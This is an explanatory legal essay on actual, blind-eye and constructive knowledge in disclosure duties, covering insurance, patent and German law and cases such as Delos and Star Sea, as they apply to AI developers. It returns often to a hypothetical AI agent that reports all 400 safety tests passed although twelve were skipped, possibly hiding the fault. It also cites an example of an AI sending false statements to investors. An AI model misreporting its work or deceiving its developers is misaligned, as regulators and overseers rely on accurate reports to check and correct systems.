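# Knowledge conditions in disclosure duties for AI: actual knowledge, constructive knowledge and reasonable search

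## Disclosure duties, what they require a party to know, and why AI makes this hard

A disclosure duty is a legal duty to give someone information they have not asked for. A business buying insurance owes one to its insurer, and an inventor applying for a US patent owes one to the patent office. Under recent laws, developers of the most powerful AI models owe comparable duties to regulators. The party that owes the information is the discloser, and the party with a right to it is the recipient. Almost every disclosure duty has a knowledge condition, which limits it to what the discloser knows or ought to know.

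The knowledge condition is fairly simple to apply when the discloser is one person, but much harder when it is a company with thousands of employees. AI adds a new difficulty because the relevant fact may be contained in an AI system without having appeared in its output. British insurance law is a good place to start because it defines its knowledge condition in unusual detail.

### Why some parties must volunteer information

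Insurance buyers often know more about the risk than the insurer does. The Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission, the public bodies that review British law and recommend reforms, gave this as the reason for requiring buyers to volunteer information (*Insurance Contract Law*, 2014). In ordinary commercial contracts, by contrast, a party must not misrepresent facts but, the Commissions noted, has no obligation to reveal facts nobody has asked about.

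The exception for insurance goes back to *Carter v Boehm*, which Lord Mansfield decided in the Court of King's Bench in 1766. Pearson's *Carter v Boehm* traces the background. The insurer had refused to pay out on Fort Marlborough, in Sumatra, because Carter had not mentioned how weak the fort was or how likely the French were to attack it. Mansfield reasoned, in a passage Fenchurch Law reproduces in *The Good, the Bad & the Ugly*, that the special facts of a risk "lie most commonly in the knowledge of the insured only", so the insurer has to trust the insured's account. The insurer still lost, because the war was public knowledge and he should have objected before signing if Carter's silence bothered him. The duty was therefore limited from the start by what the other side already knew.

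A person cannot disclose what they do not know. *What does an assured "know" for the purpose of pre-contract disclosure?*, an article comparing English and Australian law, starts from this premise. Penalising someone for silence about a fact they had no means of discovering gives the recipient no extra information. In insurance it would also defeat the point of the contract, because businesses buy cover partly against problems they have not noticed. If every hidden wiring fault voided a fire policy, for example, the policy would give little protection against fires caused by such faults. The Commissions observed that these unnoticed problems may include fraud and negligence by a business's own employees.

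If a duty covers only what the discloser actually knows, a company can reduce what it has to disclose by finding out less. The words "or ought to know" address this by extending the duty to facts that the discloser would have found with some effort. Most of the hard questions are about how much effort the duty requires.

Those words matter a great deal in business insurance because a company can breach the duty without being to blame. The official explanatory notes to the *Insurance Act 2015* confirm that even an innocent breach gives the insurer a remedy if the insurer can show that it would otherwise have refused the contract or set different terms. A company that honestly overlooked a fact it ought to have known is therefore in breach and may lose some or all of its claim.

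### The duty of fair presentation

Under section 3(1) of the *Insurance Act 2015*, a business must make "a fair presentation of the risk" to the insurer before they enter into a contract. The main requirement, in section 3(4)(a), is to disclose every material circumstance that the business knows or ought to know. The presentation must also be reasonably clear and accessible, and the business must not misrepresent anything material. The duty applies again at each renewal because the law treats a renewal as a new contract.

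It covers only business insurance, though "business" here includes charities and one-person firms as well as multinationals. Consumers owed a similar duty until a 2012 Act removed it. According to the Commissions, a consumer now need only answer the insurer's questions carefully and honestly.

Under section 7(3), a circumstance is material if it would influence a prudent insurer's judgement in deciding whether to take the risk and on what terms. The prudent insurer is hypothetical, so neither the actual underwriter's habits nor the insured's opinion settles the matter. In *Pan Atlantic v Pine Top*, a House of Lords decision that the Commissions took as the governing authority, it was enough that the fact would have an effect on the insurer's mind in weighing the risk, even if it was not decisive. One of the Commissions' examples is a company that makes valves and does not mention that some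 of them go into the safety mechanisms of petrol storage sites. That use is material because a valve failure there would probably cause serious damage.

Most of this predates AI. Section 18 of the Marine Insurance Act 1906, as reproduced in the Irish Statute Book, already required the insured to disclose every material circumstance it knew, and deemed it to know whatever it ought to know "in the ordinary course of business". Courts applied the section well beyond marine insurance. The Act did not otherwise specify whose knowledge counted or how thoroughly anyone had to search, and for a long time there was little need to. In 1906, as the Commissions pointed out, firms were smaller and clerks wrote and copied records by hand. The set of things a firm knew or ought to know looked finite.

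Electronic records ended that. By the time of the 2014 report, large companies did not know whose knowledge the test referred to, and anxious ones sent their insurers masses of unsorted documents. In a 2010 survey by Airmic, the association of corporate risk managers, 31% of participants had faced an allegation of non-disclosure within five years. One Airmic member had avoided the problem by negotiating a clause that restricted the test to "knowledge residing in the insurance department".

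The Commissions split the old phrase into two questions: whose knowledge counts as the organisation's (attribution), and what more the organisation ought to know and must do to find out (constructive knowledge). Parliament adopted most of their recommendations in the 2015 Act, which removed section 18 from the *Marine Insurance Act 1906* on 12 August 2016. The central obligation barely changed. The explanatory notes describe section 3(4)(a) of the new Act as effectively replicating section 18(1). But Parliament added definitions of knowledge in sections 4 to 6. Courts have only begun to interpret these, and the first detailed appellate ruling on what "knowledge" means under the duty came in 2025, according to Duncan Cotterill's *UK Court of Appeal rules on fair presentation*.

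### Grades of knowledge

The definitions produce three grades of knowledge. The examples in the table concern a bakery that is about to insure its premises and has faulty wiring behind its main oven.

| Grade | What it consists of | The bakery |
|---|---|---|
| Actual knowledge | A relevant person in fact knows | The owner has seen the scorched cable |
| Blind-eye knowledge | A relevant person suspects, and deliberately chooses not to confirm it | The owner smells burning every evening, suspects the cable, and tells the electrician to leave that wall alone |
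| Constructive knowledge | Nobody relevant knows, but a reasonable search would have revealed the fact | The electrician's report on the cable lies unopened in the office |
| None | No relevant person knows or suspects, and a reasonable search would have revealed nothing | The fault is inside the wall and has given no sign |

The owner must disclose the fault in the first three rows. Section 6(1) treats blind-eye knowledge as knowledge. Constructive knowledge depends on the reasonable search in section 4(6), so a discloser is taken to know the expected results of the enquiries and checks it should make. In the last row, the owner has no duty to disclose the fault, and the insurer bears the risk.

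Other duties cover only what a person actually knows. In US patent applications, 37 CFR 1.56 (eCFR, *Duty to disclose information material to patentability*) requires inventors, the attorneys or agents who handle the application, and others with a substantive part in it each to disclose "all information known to that individual to be material". Because the duty falls on individuals, there is no need to decide what an organisation knows. The regulation does not require a search, but it encourages applicants to examine certain documents carefully, such as the search reports of foreign patent offices.

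The patent duty is also narrower because it covers only information that the individual knows is material, according to the USPTO (2021), the office that receives these disclosures. An attorney who has read a document and honestly failed to see its importance is therefore outside the duty, whereas the same mistake would not excuse the valve company.

Even so, people cannot avoid a duty based on actual knowledge at will. *Sources of Information under 37 CFR 1.56*, a section of the patent office's manual for examiners reprinted by CLFIP, quotes a 2001 appeal ruling that a person with notice of apparently material information "cannot ignore that notice" to avoid having to disclose it. That is close to the blind-eye row of the table. The two systems differ on the unopened report. The bakery must disclose what is in it, but a patent applicant with no inkling of an equivalent document does not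 have to disclose that document's contents.

### What an AI system may hold without stating it

All of these rules assume that someone either knows a fact or could read it in a record, an assumption that does not fit AI systems very well.

A language model is a large mathematical function that its developers have trained on text until it predicts well what comes next. To produce a reply, it converts the existing text into numbers and passes them through many layers of arithmetic to calculate a probability for each possible next word or fragment. It adds one to the text and repeats the process. The numbers it computes along the way are called activations. An AI agent is a model connected to software that lets it act, such as by running programs or sending messages. The Law Commission's *AI and the Law* (2025) describes the aim as carrying out complex, multi-step tasks with little or no human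 input.

A model's output is a poor guide to all the information it holds. Latent knowledge is information that a model holds and can use but does not state. For example, a model told to play a shopkeeper who has never heard of France will deny knowing the capital, but it will answer "Paris" when told to drop the part. Asking again is enough in this case, but it works less well if nobody suspects that there is anything to ask about, or if the model keeps giving the same wrong answer. Researchers on eliciting latent knowledge therefore also try to read the model's activations directly.

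A model's activations are hard to interpret because the numbers come without labels. A developer can copy out every activation behind a sentence and still be unable to say what the model was representing when it wrote it. The Law Commission uses "opacity" for the general problem that even technical experts struggle to tell why a model produces the output it does. An unread file in a cabinet is different because anyone who opens it can understand it.

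### Who the discloser might be

The developer that trained the system may be the party that discloses, typically to a regulator. The developer has the best access to the model's internals, and usually to its test records.

Suppose a manufacturer lets an AI agent assemble the information for its insurance application. The manufacturer owes the duty of fair presentation, but because it only uses the agent, it may have no way of examining it beyond reading what it wrote, and it will not always do that. *Law Commission publishes discussion paper on AI legal challenges*, from PPC Land, highlights the Commission's example of a company whose autonomous system writes to investors while no human checks the individual statements. If an offence requires knowledge, a prosecutor then struggles to find a person who had it.

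The system itself could also be a discloser, under a rule that it must volunteer certain information to its overseers, the people responsible for checking its work. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an expert group on how English law applies to new technology, published a statement on AI harms on 7 July 2026, according to Freshfields. SCL reports in *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* that the Taskforce's position is that an AI system has no legal personality and cannot owe duties in its own right. The rule therefore could not be a legal duty in English law and would have to come from the system's training or instructions. It would still need a knowledge condition, as the legal duties do, because a system cannot report a fault that it has not registered.

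The knowledge condition is hard to apply to the developer and the user company because it is unclear whether something inside a machine counts as known to the organisation, or as something it should have found. When the system itself is the discloser, we must first decide whether it knew anything at all.

### The test-log case

To illustrate these questions, suppose an AI agent working for a developer is assigned 400 safety tests on a new model and reports that all of them passed. A configuration fault caused twelve to be skipped, so the report is based on 388 results. The developer then files a safety statement with a regulator.

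In version A, a stored log shows the twelve skipped tests, but no human has read it. In version B, no record of them survives, and only the agent's activations suggest that it registered the fault.

Twelve tests are 3% of the total, and the regulator might have accepted the model without them. Under the insurance test of materiality, that would not excuse leaving them out if the gap would have had some effect on a careful regulator's judgement. It probably would have, because the report counts each skipped test as a pass even though the danger was not examined.

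Version A resembles the unopened electrician's report. No person at the developer has actual knowledge, so a duty modelled on the patent rule would not cover the skipped tests. A duty that includes reasonable search might well cover them, depending on whether a sensible developer would have checked the log against the agent's summary. Version A is less clear than it looks under a rule that binds the agent itself, because test software can write a log automatically and the entry does not show that the agent ever took it in.

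Version B is more like the fault inside the wall, which the bakery owner need not disclose. But nothing in the bakery had registered that fault, whereas the agent may have registered the problem before it wrote that every test had passed. The developer may also have tools that could detect the trace this left.

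## Actual knowledge, deliberate ignorance and whose mind counts

In the test-log case, nobody at the developer has read the stored log or examined the agent's activations. A company can only learn things through somebody, so whether the developer still knew about the twelve skipped tests depends on the rule of attribution, which determines whose knowledge counts as the company's. The more people the rule includes, the more the company knows and the more it has to disclose.

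### The people whose knowledge counts

Under section 4(3) of the *Insurance Act 2015*, an organisation "knows only" what one or more of its senior managers or the individuals responsible for its insurance know. According to the Act's explanatory notes, for this duty the phrase replaces the attribution rules that courts had developed. A court therefore cannot count what a night-shift foreman outside those two groups knew, even if it thinks that would be fairer.

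Senior management, under section 4(8)(c), means the individuals who play significant roles in deciding how the organisation manages or organises its activities. The people responsible for insurance, under section 4(8)(b), include anyone who takes part in obtaining the insurance on the organisation's behalf, whether they work for the organisation or for its agent. The notes mention the risk manager and any employee who helps to collect the data, and a broker may count too.

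A sole trader has no senior management, so under section 4(2) the trader's knowledge includes that of whoever arranges the insurance. If the bakery owner's broker has seen the scorched cable, the owner legally knows about it even if the broker never mentioned it.

This could be harsh, because brokers hold secrets for many clients. If the broker learned in confidence, while working for a rival bakery, that a certain make of oven has dangerous wiring, that information does not count as the first bakery's knowledge under section 4(4). The exception covers confidential information that an agent, or an agent's employee, acquired through a business relationship with someone unconnected with the insurance contract. Section 4(5) treats the insured and anyone else the policy covers as connected, and for reinsurance it adds the people connected with the underlying policy.

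Section 6(2) of the Act preserves an older common law rule, the *Hampshire Land* principle, under which a company does not acquire knowledge of a fraud from the officer committing it against the company. Without this rule, on a literal reading of the Act, a company whose finance director was stealing from it would know about the theft, because the director is part of its senior management. The company would then breach its duty by not telling the insurer.

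According to the notes, courts will probably keep both groups fairly small because what their members know is attributed directly to the company. A middle manager's knowledge may still matter, but only if a reasonable search would have uncovered it.

### Function rather than title

In *Delos Shipholding SA & Ors v Allianz Global Corporate and Speciality SE* (Court of Appeal, 2025), a $37.5 million claim depended partly on whether one man belonged to senior management. In February 2019 the bulk carrier *Win Win* anchored just inside Indonesian waters, near Singapore, to wait for orders. Hundreds of ships had used the area for years without trouble, but the Indonesian Navy had just started arresting ships there. It detained the *Win Win* for almost eleven months, and under the ship's war risks policy, six months' detention counted as a total loss.

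The insurers refused to pay partly because nobody had told them about criminal charges against Evangelos Bairactaris, a Greek maritime lawyer. He was the only director of Delos, the Marshall Islands company that was the ship's registered owner. The charges accused him of belonging to an organised crime gang. Nobody else connected with the owners knew about them, including the shipping group's insurance manager, so Delos had actual knowledge only if Bairactaris was part of its senior management.

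Bairactaris was formally Delos's sole director, President, Secretary and Treasurer, with very extensive powers, but he signed what the Moundreas family, who owned the group, told him to sign. The trial judge, Mrs Justice Dias, found that he exercised no independent judgement and made no decisions. The insurers replied that the sole director of a company with no employees must be its senior management, since nobody else could be. They also argued that Delos did only legal and financial paperwork, which Bairactaris handled.

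Lord Justice Males, with whom the other two judges agreed, rejected both arguments. Delos entered into contracts for the ship's voyages and earned money from them, so its business was operating a ship for profit. Even if its business had been paperwork, Bairactaris "simply did what he was told". Most directors will meet the statutory definition, but no rule of law treats a director as meeting it when the facts show otherwise.

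The trial judge seems to have thought that Delos had no senior management at all, and saw nothing odd in that. Males disagreed with her on this point. He identified at least two members, Nikolaos Moundreas and his son Georgios, because they made the decisions, whether or not they held any formal position in the company. Neither knew about the charges, and the court also held that a reasonable search did not require anyone to ask Bairactaris about them.

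Because the definition depends on function, the knowledge of a company's real decision-makers counts even if they are kept off the board, and a figurehead's knowledge does not. If a reporting law for AI developers used the same definition, an executive who decides whether a model is safe enough to release would probably count, whatever their title. The engineer who runs the tests probably would not, unless that engineer also helped prepare the disclosure and the law had an equivalent of the insurance group.

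### Suspecting something and choosing not to check

A relevant person could try to avoid knowledge by not asking questions. Section 6(1) therefore extends knowledge to matters that the individual suspected and would have known about "but for deliberately refraining from confirming them or enquiring about them". The person must have had the suspicion and chosen not to check it, and checking must have been enough to give them the knowledge.

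The leading case is the House of Lords' *Manifest Shipping Company Ltd v Uni-Polaris Shipping Company Ltd (Star Sea)* (2001), which concerned a fire on a cargo ship. In May 1990, an engineer's cutting torch started the fire in the engine-room workshop. Extinguishers failed to put it out, as did the ship's carbon dioxide system, which the master released after about two and a half hours. The insurers argued that the ship was unseaworthy when she sailed because the master was incompetent and because the dampers, which should have helped contain a fire, were defective. This would defeat the claim only if the owners had been privy to the unseaworthiness. Nobody claimed that the owners actually knew, so the insurers relied on blind-eye knowledge.

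They lost. Lord Clyde held that a person must have a conscious reason for not looking, which means at least suspecting the unwelcome fact and refusing to look into it. The trial judge had not found that anyone whose mind counted as the owners' suspected either problem. The case summary *Manifest Shipping Co Ltd v Uni-Polaris Shipping Co Ltd and Others* reproduces a passage in which Lord Scott traced the phrase to the battle of Copenhagen, where Nelson put the telescope to his blind eye to avoid seeing what he knew was there.

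An English judge had already distinguished carelessness from deliberate ignorance in 1935. In *The Gloria*, Mr Justice Branson thought that an owner might be privy to unseaworthiness if he had reason to believe in it and deliberately avoided an examination. Merely failing to take precautions was not enough, even if they would have revealed the problem. The difference is that Nelson already has a belief about the particular fact and is avoiding confirmation, while a careless owner has no belief about it. If carelessness counted as knowledge, every duty limited to actual knowledge would become a duty to take care, which is different and much more demanding.

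American law draws a similar line in a slightly different place. In *Global-Tech Appliances, Inc. v. SEB S.A.* (2011), the U.S. Supreme Court considered whether a company that induces someone else to infringe a patent must know that the acts are infringing. According to Foley & Lardner's *Supreme Court Says Willful Blindness Can Satisfy Knowledge Requirement For Induced Infringment*, Pentalpha, a Hong Kong manufacturer, bought a competitor's deep fryer and copied everything except its cosmetic features. Pentalpha then asked a US patent attorney for an opinion that it was free to sell the product, without telling the attorney that it had copied anything.

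The Court decided that knowledge was necessary but that "willful blindness" could supply it. The test, reprinted in the Vermont Legislature's *Willful Blindness* (2024), requires that the defendant subjectively believe there is a high probability that the fact exists and take deliberate actions to avoid learning of it. The Court set this standard above both recklessness and negligence. It looks stricter than section 6(1), under which a suspicion may be weaker than a belief in a high probability, and no action is needed beyond deliberately not asking. Under either test, somebody must have had the fact in mind.

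A developer's general awareness that AI agents sometimes misreport their work would therefore not amount to blind-eye knowledge of the skipped tests. Almost every developer has that awareness, and if it were enough, they would be treated as knowing of every false report their systems produced. In a 2021 case against HSBC over a Ponzi scheme, the English Court of Appeal required a "targeted suspicion" and a decision not to ask questions that might confirm it. The complaint was essentially that management had run the bank in a way that meant nobody realised the scheme existed, which the court called negligence. A developer that sets up its testing so that no human opens a log is in much the same position.

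Suppose that a senior safety manager at the developer reads the agent's report, thinks that 400 passes out of 400 looks wrong, and tells a colleague to leave the log alone. In version A this is blind-eye knowledge, because opening the log would have settled the matter. Version B is harder because there is no log, so checking would mean trying to interpret the agent's activations. If the available tools could not have given the manager an answer, the manager would not have gained knowledge by using them, and section 6(1) does not apply on its wording, however bad the motive. Lord Scott's description of blind-eye knowledge requires only the suspicion and the decision not to look, whether or not looking would have given an answer.

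### Adding up what different people know

In large organisations, people often each know part of a fact that nobody knows in full. One manager at the developer might know that a configuration fault stopped some jobs on Tuesday, while another knows that the safety tests ran on Tuesday. If both belong to senior management, section 4(3) attributes both facts to the company, because only one individual needs to know each fact. It is less clear whether the company also knows that the fault affected the tests, because nobody has drawn that conclusion.

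English courts refuse to do this kind of addition when the allegation is dishonesty. *Veranova Bidco LP v Johnson Matthey PLC* (2026), another High Court judgment by Mrs Justice Dias, arose from Johnson Matthey's sale of a pharmaceutical business. The business's largest customer for one drug ingredient had received a rival offer of around $8 a gram, half what it was paying. The buyer of the business said it had been given the impression that the price would fall only to $12 or $13. Johnson Matthey had warranted that the business was not renegotiating any key contract in a way that would harm it, and the judge found this warranty false. But the sale agreement allowed the buyer to sue only for fraud or wilful misconduct.

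The buyer mainly argued that the company had committed fraud because the warranty was false and senior executives knew the facts that made it false, but the claim failed. The chief executive knew about the rival offer, but the judge was not satisfied that he knew enough about the warranty to realise that the offer was relevant to it. Lawyers had run the disclosure process, and he had no part in the details. The judge held that at least one person must have a dishonest state of mind. That person need not know the exact text of the warranty, but must either know enough of it to appreciate that the facts matter or not care what warranties the company gives. A company is not dishonest merely because one person innocently knew the facts and another innocently knew the promise.

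Parties can agree otherwise. The High Court distinguished *Synthos v Ineos*, decided earlier in 2026, in which a clause deemed the actual knowledge of certain people to be the company's. The judge in that case read the clause as allowing the court to combine those people's knowledge. The warranty there also concerned what the seller was aware of, so its truth depended directly on the seller's knowledge.

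The best-known authority for adding up employees' knowledge is an American case, *United States v Bank of New England* (1987). Federal law required banks to report every cash transaction above $10,000, and the bank had failed to report a customer who repeatedly withdrew more than that by presenting several smaller cheques at once. The trial judge told the jury that if different employees each knew part of the reporting requirement, the bank knew all of it, and the appeal court approved. *Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) quotes the appeal court's reasoning that corporations "compartmentalize knowledge" and that a corporation knows the sum of those compartments. Otherwise, a bank could escape its reporting duty by dividing the work among enough employees.

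The conflict with *Veranova* is smaller than it looks. The offence required wilfulness as well as knowledge, and the court looked separately for evidence that the bank had been flagrantly indifferent to its duties. American courts are also more cautious about combining employees' knowledge when the allegation is closer to fraud. In 2010 a federal appeals court in Washington refused to let the government combine what various employees innocently knew to prove that a contractor had knowingly made false claims. Adding up facts is fairly easy to justify, since a company can reasonably be expected to make its departments share information, but employees' innocent states of mind do not add up to a guilty one in the same way.

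For disclosure duties, this suggests treating breach and blame separately. An innocent breach of the duty of fair presentation still gives the insurer a remedy, so one can ask what the organisation knew without first finding a dishonest person. But under section 8(5), a breach is deliberate or reckless only if the insured knew that it was in breach or did not care whether it was. The insurer may then avoid the policy and keep the premiums. The reasoning in *Veranova* would probably count against an insurer that tried to prove such a breach by combining what two honest managers knew.

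### What a firm has in its files

German law goes further than section 4(3) in one respect, because it can treat a firm as knowing what is in its files. The leading decision, V ZR 239/94 of 2 February 1996, came from the Bundesgerichtshof (BGH), Germany's highest court for civil cases, and concerned a sale of contaminated land. The BGH reasoned that someone who buys land from an organisation should not be worse off than someone who buys from a single owner, who would remember the contamination, just because the employee who learned about it works in another department or has left.

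An organisation must therefore record information that is likely to matter later, keep it available for a suitable time, and consult it when there is reason to. If it fails to, the law treats it as knowing what it would have known if it had. But whether the organisation should have recorded something depends on how important it seemed when someone came across it, and an employee need not search the archive without a particular reason.

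The BGH also refuses to infer dishonesty from stored knowledge. *Sittenwidrige Schädigung bei der Beteiligung an einer Fondsgesellschaft* (BGH 2016) concerned an investor who had bought into a fund in reliance on a defective prospectus and sued under a provision on intentional and immoral harm. A properly appointed representative of the company, such as a managing director, had to meet all the requirements of that provision personally. According to the official headnotes, which Haufe reproduces, a court cannot assemble employees' separate pieces of knowledge into a conscious deception like a mosaic. The BGH (2021) applied this reasoning even more strongly to knowledge spread across separate companies in one group.

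Version A of the test-log case fits the stored-files rule quite well. Safety test results are the kind of information a careful developer records, and filing a safety statement with a regulator is a good reason to consult them. A German court could therefore attribute the log's contents to the developer as knowledge. Under the Insurance Act, the same log would matter only through the reasonable search requirement. This difference in classification could decide the outcome under a duty that covers only what the discloser knows.

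The rule is much harder to apply in version B. The developer could have saved the agent's activations, but no one would have learned about the skipped tests as a result. The duty to record also assumes that someone recognises a piece of information as worth recording, and here only the agent could have done so.

### Where an AI system fits

Section 4 uses the word "individuals" throughout, and in a British statute an individual is a human being. The contents of an AI system are therefore not part of a company's actual knowledge under the Act. This has an odd result when a company automates data collection for its insurance application. A person who does that work belongs to the group responsible for insurance, so the company knows whatever they know. If an AI agent does it instead, the company does not know what the agent found until someone whose knowledge counts under section 4 reads the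 output. *Delos* does not help an insurer here, because the court used function to decide which human beings' knowledge counted.

The collective-knowledge doctrine does not solve the problem either, because it combines what employees know, and in the test-log case no employee knows any of the relevant facts.

The Law Commission takes the same starting point for English law generally, asking whether the relevant person had the knowledge, not whether the AI system did. In its example of the AI system that writes to investors unchecked, the system learns that false claims about the company's products are more persuasive and starts making them. The offence in question, under section 89 of the Financial Services Act 2012, is knowingly or recklessly making false statements to induce investment.

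Since no employee knew of any particular statement, the prosecutor could instead try to prove recklessness, which requires that the company was aware of a risk that the system would send false statements and unreasonably took that risk. The Law Commission doubts that this would be easy to prove if the behaviour was unforeseen or seemed very unlikely, especially if the company had trained and deployed the system carefully. It does not conclude that the law must change. Harm caused by humans also sometimes goes without legal liability, and whether a particular gap is acceptable depends on what the liability is meant to achieve.

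In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), a Singapore court assessed B2C2's knowledge by looking at what the person who wrote its trading software knew. A fault at Quoine's cryptocurrency exchange had left the exchange short of price data, and B2C2's program sold ether for bitcoin at about 250 times the market rate, using a fallback price that its programmer had set for when data ran out. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued. One of Quoine's defences depended on showing that B2C2 knew the other side was trading under a mistake, although nobody at B2C2 had been watching the trades.

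A majority of the Singapore Court of Appeal held that the relevant knowledge was the programmer's, from the time he wrote the program until the trades took place. He had not set the price expecting someone to accept it by mistake, so the defence failed. Lord Mance dissented and would have asked what an honest and reasonable trader would have thought on learning what the program had done.

The majority's approach makes sense for the software in that case, which was deterministic (the same inputs always produced the same output) and followed rules that a person had written, so the programmer's intentions are good evidence of what the program was for. The approach works poorly for a language model. No engineer wrote a rule telling the agent to report 400 passes. That behaviour came from training, and asking the developer's staff what they intended would probably reveal only that they wanted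 accurate reports. Lord Mance's question is easier to apply to a language model because it does not depend on who wrote what, but it replaces actual knowledge with what a reasonable person would have realised.

### Two proposals for counting more

In *The Extended Corporate Mind* (2020), the law professor Mihailis Diamantis argued that the law should sometimes treat a corporation as knowing the information on its servers and intending the decisions its automated systems reach. He borrowed the idea from the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers, who suggested in 1998 that a man with memory loss who relies on a notebook keeps some of his beliefs in it, because the notebook does for him what memory does for other people. Diamantis thought algorithms could play the same part in a corporation's thinking. He worried that companies would become harder to hold responsible as they moved decisions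 from employees to machines.

This is a good answer to the data collector problem. If a company acts on what its agent has found, it seems wrong that the company should know less than it would if a clerk had done the same work. But the notebook counts as part of its owner's mind partly because he can consult it easily and trusts what he reads there. A log that employees routinely check might meet that condition, but activations that no employee can interpret do not, so the analogy is weakest in version B. A defender of Diamantis could reply that the agent uses those activations and is the part of the company doing the thinking. That reply works only if the agent registered the fault, which is the point in dispute.

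A further difficulty arises if the agent hid the fault. The *Hampshire Land* principle exists because it is unfair to treat a company as knowing what a dishonest officer is concealing from it. An agent that deceives its developer raises much the same concern. A rule that attributed all of an agent's knowledge to its developer would probably need a similar exception, which could cover some of the cases regulators care about most.

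Mukherjee and Chang want courts to use an AI system's observable characteristics as evidence about the people who built and used it, without treating the AI as a legal person or a mind. What the system was optimised for would be evidence of intent, its safety design would be evidence of care, and its ability to predict outcomes would be evidence of what its developer could have foreseen. This last category includes what they call "embedded knowledge", so a developer that trains a model on text describing certain risks could not later claim ignorance of them. They compare training to research, and rely on the American product liability rule that a seller is charged with knowledge of what reasonable testing would reveal.

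The argument has some force against a developer that calls a well-documented danger unforeseeable. But a training set contains far too much to serve as a test of what its developer knows. The Law Commission notes that a person reading day and night would need thousands of years to finish the data used to train a leading language model. That data also contains errors, fiction and contradictions, so a developer presumed to know all of it would "know" many things that are false.

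A model can also be trained on a text without registering what it implies. Suppose a manual in the training set warned that a certain setting makes the test software skip tests without raising an error. The model might have learned nothing usable from that page, or it might be able to repeat the warning but fail to connect it with the configuration file it is reading. And the manual cannot show that twelve tests were skipped in this particular run, because the developer collected the training data before the run. At most, it shows that the developer could have foreseen this type of fault.

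In a negligence claim that may be enough, because the claimant usually has to show only that the general kind of harm was foreseeable. Most of the cases Mukherjee and Chang discuss concern liability for harm, but a disclosure duty covers particular facts. A regulator that wants to know how many tests ran learns little from being told that tests are sometimes skipped.

Mukherjee and Chang's other type of evidence is much closer to what a disclosure duty needs. Some systems produce risk scores or log warnings as they work, and Mukherjee and Chang compare these to the internal safety reports that courts already use against manufacturers. A logged warning that twelve tests did not run would be specific and dated, and any employee could read it. Under section 4 of the Insurance Act, the developer would still lack actual knowledge until a relevant person opened the log, unless someone had suspected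 the problem and deliberately not opened it. If neither had happened, the regulator would have to argue that the developer should have looked.

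## Reasonable search and what a discloser ought to know

Constructive knowledge concerns whether the developer should have looked. Under section 4(6) of the *Insurance Act 2015*, an insured ought to know what a reasonable search of the information available to it should have revealed. It can search by making enquiries "or by any other means". Section 4(7) extends the search to information held by other people, such as the insured's agent.

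The Law Commission and the Scottish Law Commission, which proposed the rule, described it as a duty to take positive steps. But the *Insurance Act 2015* has no separate penalty for failing to search, so a company that never looks is in breach only if a reasonable search should have revealed something material. Lawyers disagree about how new the rule is. Duncan Cotterill calls it an important innovation because, on its reading, the old law covered only what a policyholder knew or chose to ignore. According to the Act's explanatory notes, the rule largely codifies principles from earlier cases.

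The search can go well beyond the people whose knowledge counts as the company's. If a broker arranges the policy, the only people at the brokerage whose knowledge counts are those working on it. But a reasonable search may cover the whole brokerage's files and those of lawyers, technical advisers and suppliers who had nothing to do with the insurance. The Commissions gave the example of a solicitor, who may hold information relevant to a professional indemnity policy but not to a buildings policy. The search covers only information available to the company, which excludes what the solicitor holds in confidence for other clients. If the company leaves the search to its broker and the broker does it badly, the failure counts as the company's own.

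### Reason to know and should know

Section 4(6) can require a company to find things out, whereas a weaker rule would require people only to draw obvious conclusions from facts they already have. American lawyers have a term for each rule, taken from section 12 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, an influential summary of US case law. Someone has "reason to know" a fact if they have information from which a reasonable person would infer it, or would act as if it were true. Someone "should know" a fact if a reasonable person would have found it out while carrying out a duty to somebody else.

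According to CLM's *Unfair Standard?*, a California court held that "reason to know" does not include "inquiry notice", or notice of what an investigation would have turned up. A school principal was therefore not liable for what she would have discovered by secretly examining a teacher's desk or computer. The definition of notice in the Minnesota Revisor of Statutes' *Knowledge and Notice* has the same limit, covering what a person has reason to know "from all of the facts known to the person at the time in question".

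Suppose the safety manager in the test-log case receives the agent's report of 400 passes and, in the same week, a computing bill for 388 test runs. She reads both but never compares them. She has reason to know that some tests did not run, because she could work it out from the two documents. She does not have blind-eye knowledge, which requires suspecting the problem. If the bill went to the accounts department instead, she would have no reason to know, and she would have to check the log only if she had a duty to find out.

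A reporting law that used "reason to know" would therefore not cover version A in most cases, though the standard sounds demanding. The word "should" also doesn't settle whether a statute covers version A, unless the statute makes clear that the discloser has to look.

### How much searching is reasonable

In *Delos*, the case about the *Win Win* and its nominee director, the Court of Appeal divided section 4(6) into two questions of fact: what search the insured should reasonably have carried out, and what that search should reasonably have revealed.

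Before the Act, there was a dispute about whose standards applied to the search. Under a subjective test, a company ought to know what its risk manager would have found, given its actual filing and staff, however bad. Under an objective test, it ought to know what would have been found in a reasonably well-run company. The 1997 edition of *Arnould*, the leading textbook on marine insurance, favoured the subjective test. It argued that an objective test would amount to insuring only prudent businesses, when one purpose of insurance is to cover negligent management. By 2008 *Arnould*, under new editors, had noted a move towards judging the insured against "a reasonable, prudent insured in that class".

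The Commissions adopted the 2008 version and, as CMS reports, so did the trial judge in *Delos*. The words "in that class" make the test less harsh than it sounds, because a court compares a corner shop with other corner shops. The Commissions expected a company with five employees to search differently from one with five thousand. The larger company could not question everybody, but it might consult all managers above a certain level. For large contracts, the Commissions hoped that the insurer and the insured would agree on the search in advance, as a regulator and an AI developer could also do.

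The insurers in *Delos* suggested two questions that the shipping group should have asked Bairactaris, the nominee director. The first was whether he was facing criminal proceedings. The trial judge thought it unreasonable to expect the group to ask this of a respected lawyer whom it had trusted for years and whose role was so limited. The second was whether he knew of any circumstances that might affect the risk. She thought the group could reasonably have regarded this question as pointless, since he had nothing to do with running or insuring the ship.

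She also concluded that Bairactaris would have disclosed the charges if someone had asked about them directly, though nobody had a good reason to do so. It was much less clear that he would have mentioned them in reply to the general question, because he did not think they affected his work.

On appeal the insurers relied only on the general question, and lost again. Lord Justice Males pointed out that everyone in the group knew Bairactaris had no commercial or technical knowledge of the ship. Asking him about the risk would have been "an obscure way of asking" whether he was fit to be a director. The Court of Appeal also thought it relevant that no evidence showed other Greek shipping groups asking their nominee directors either question, although such directors are common.

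That last point could help AI developers more than it should. If no developer checks its agents' reports against the logs, each can cite the others' practice to argue that its own was reasonable. But the test remains objective, so common practice is only evidence of what is reasonable, and it is weaker evidence in a young industry, where developers may have skipped a check because they had not thought of it.

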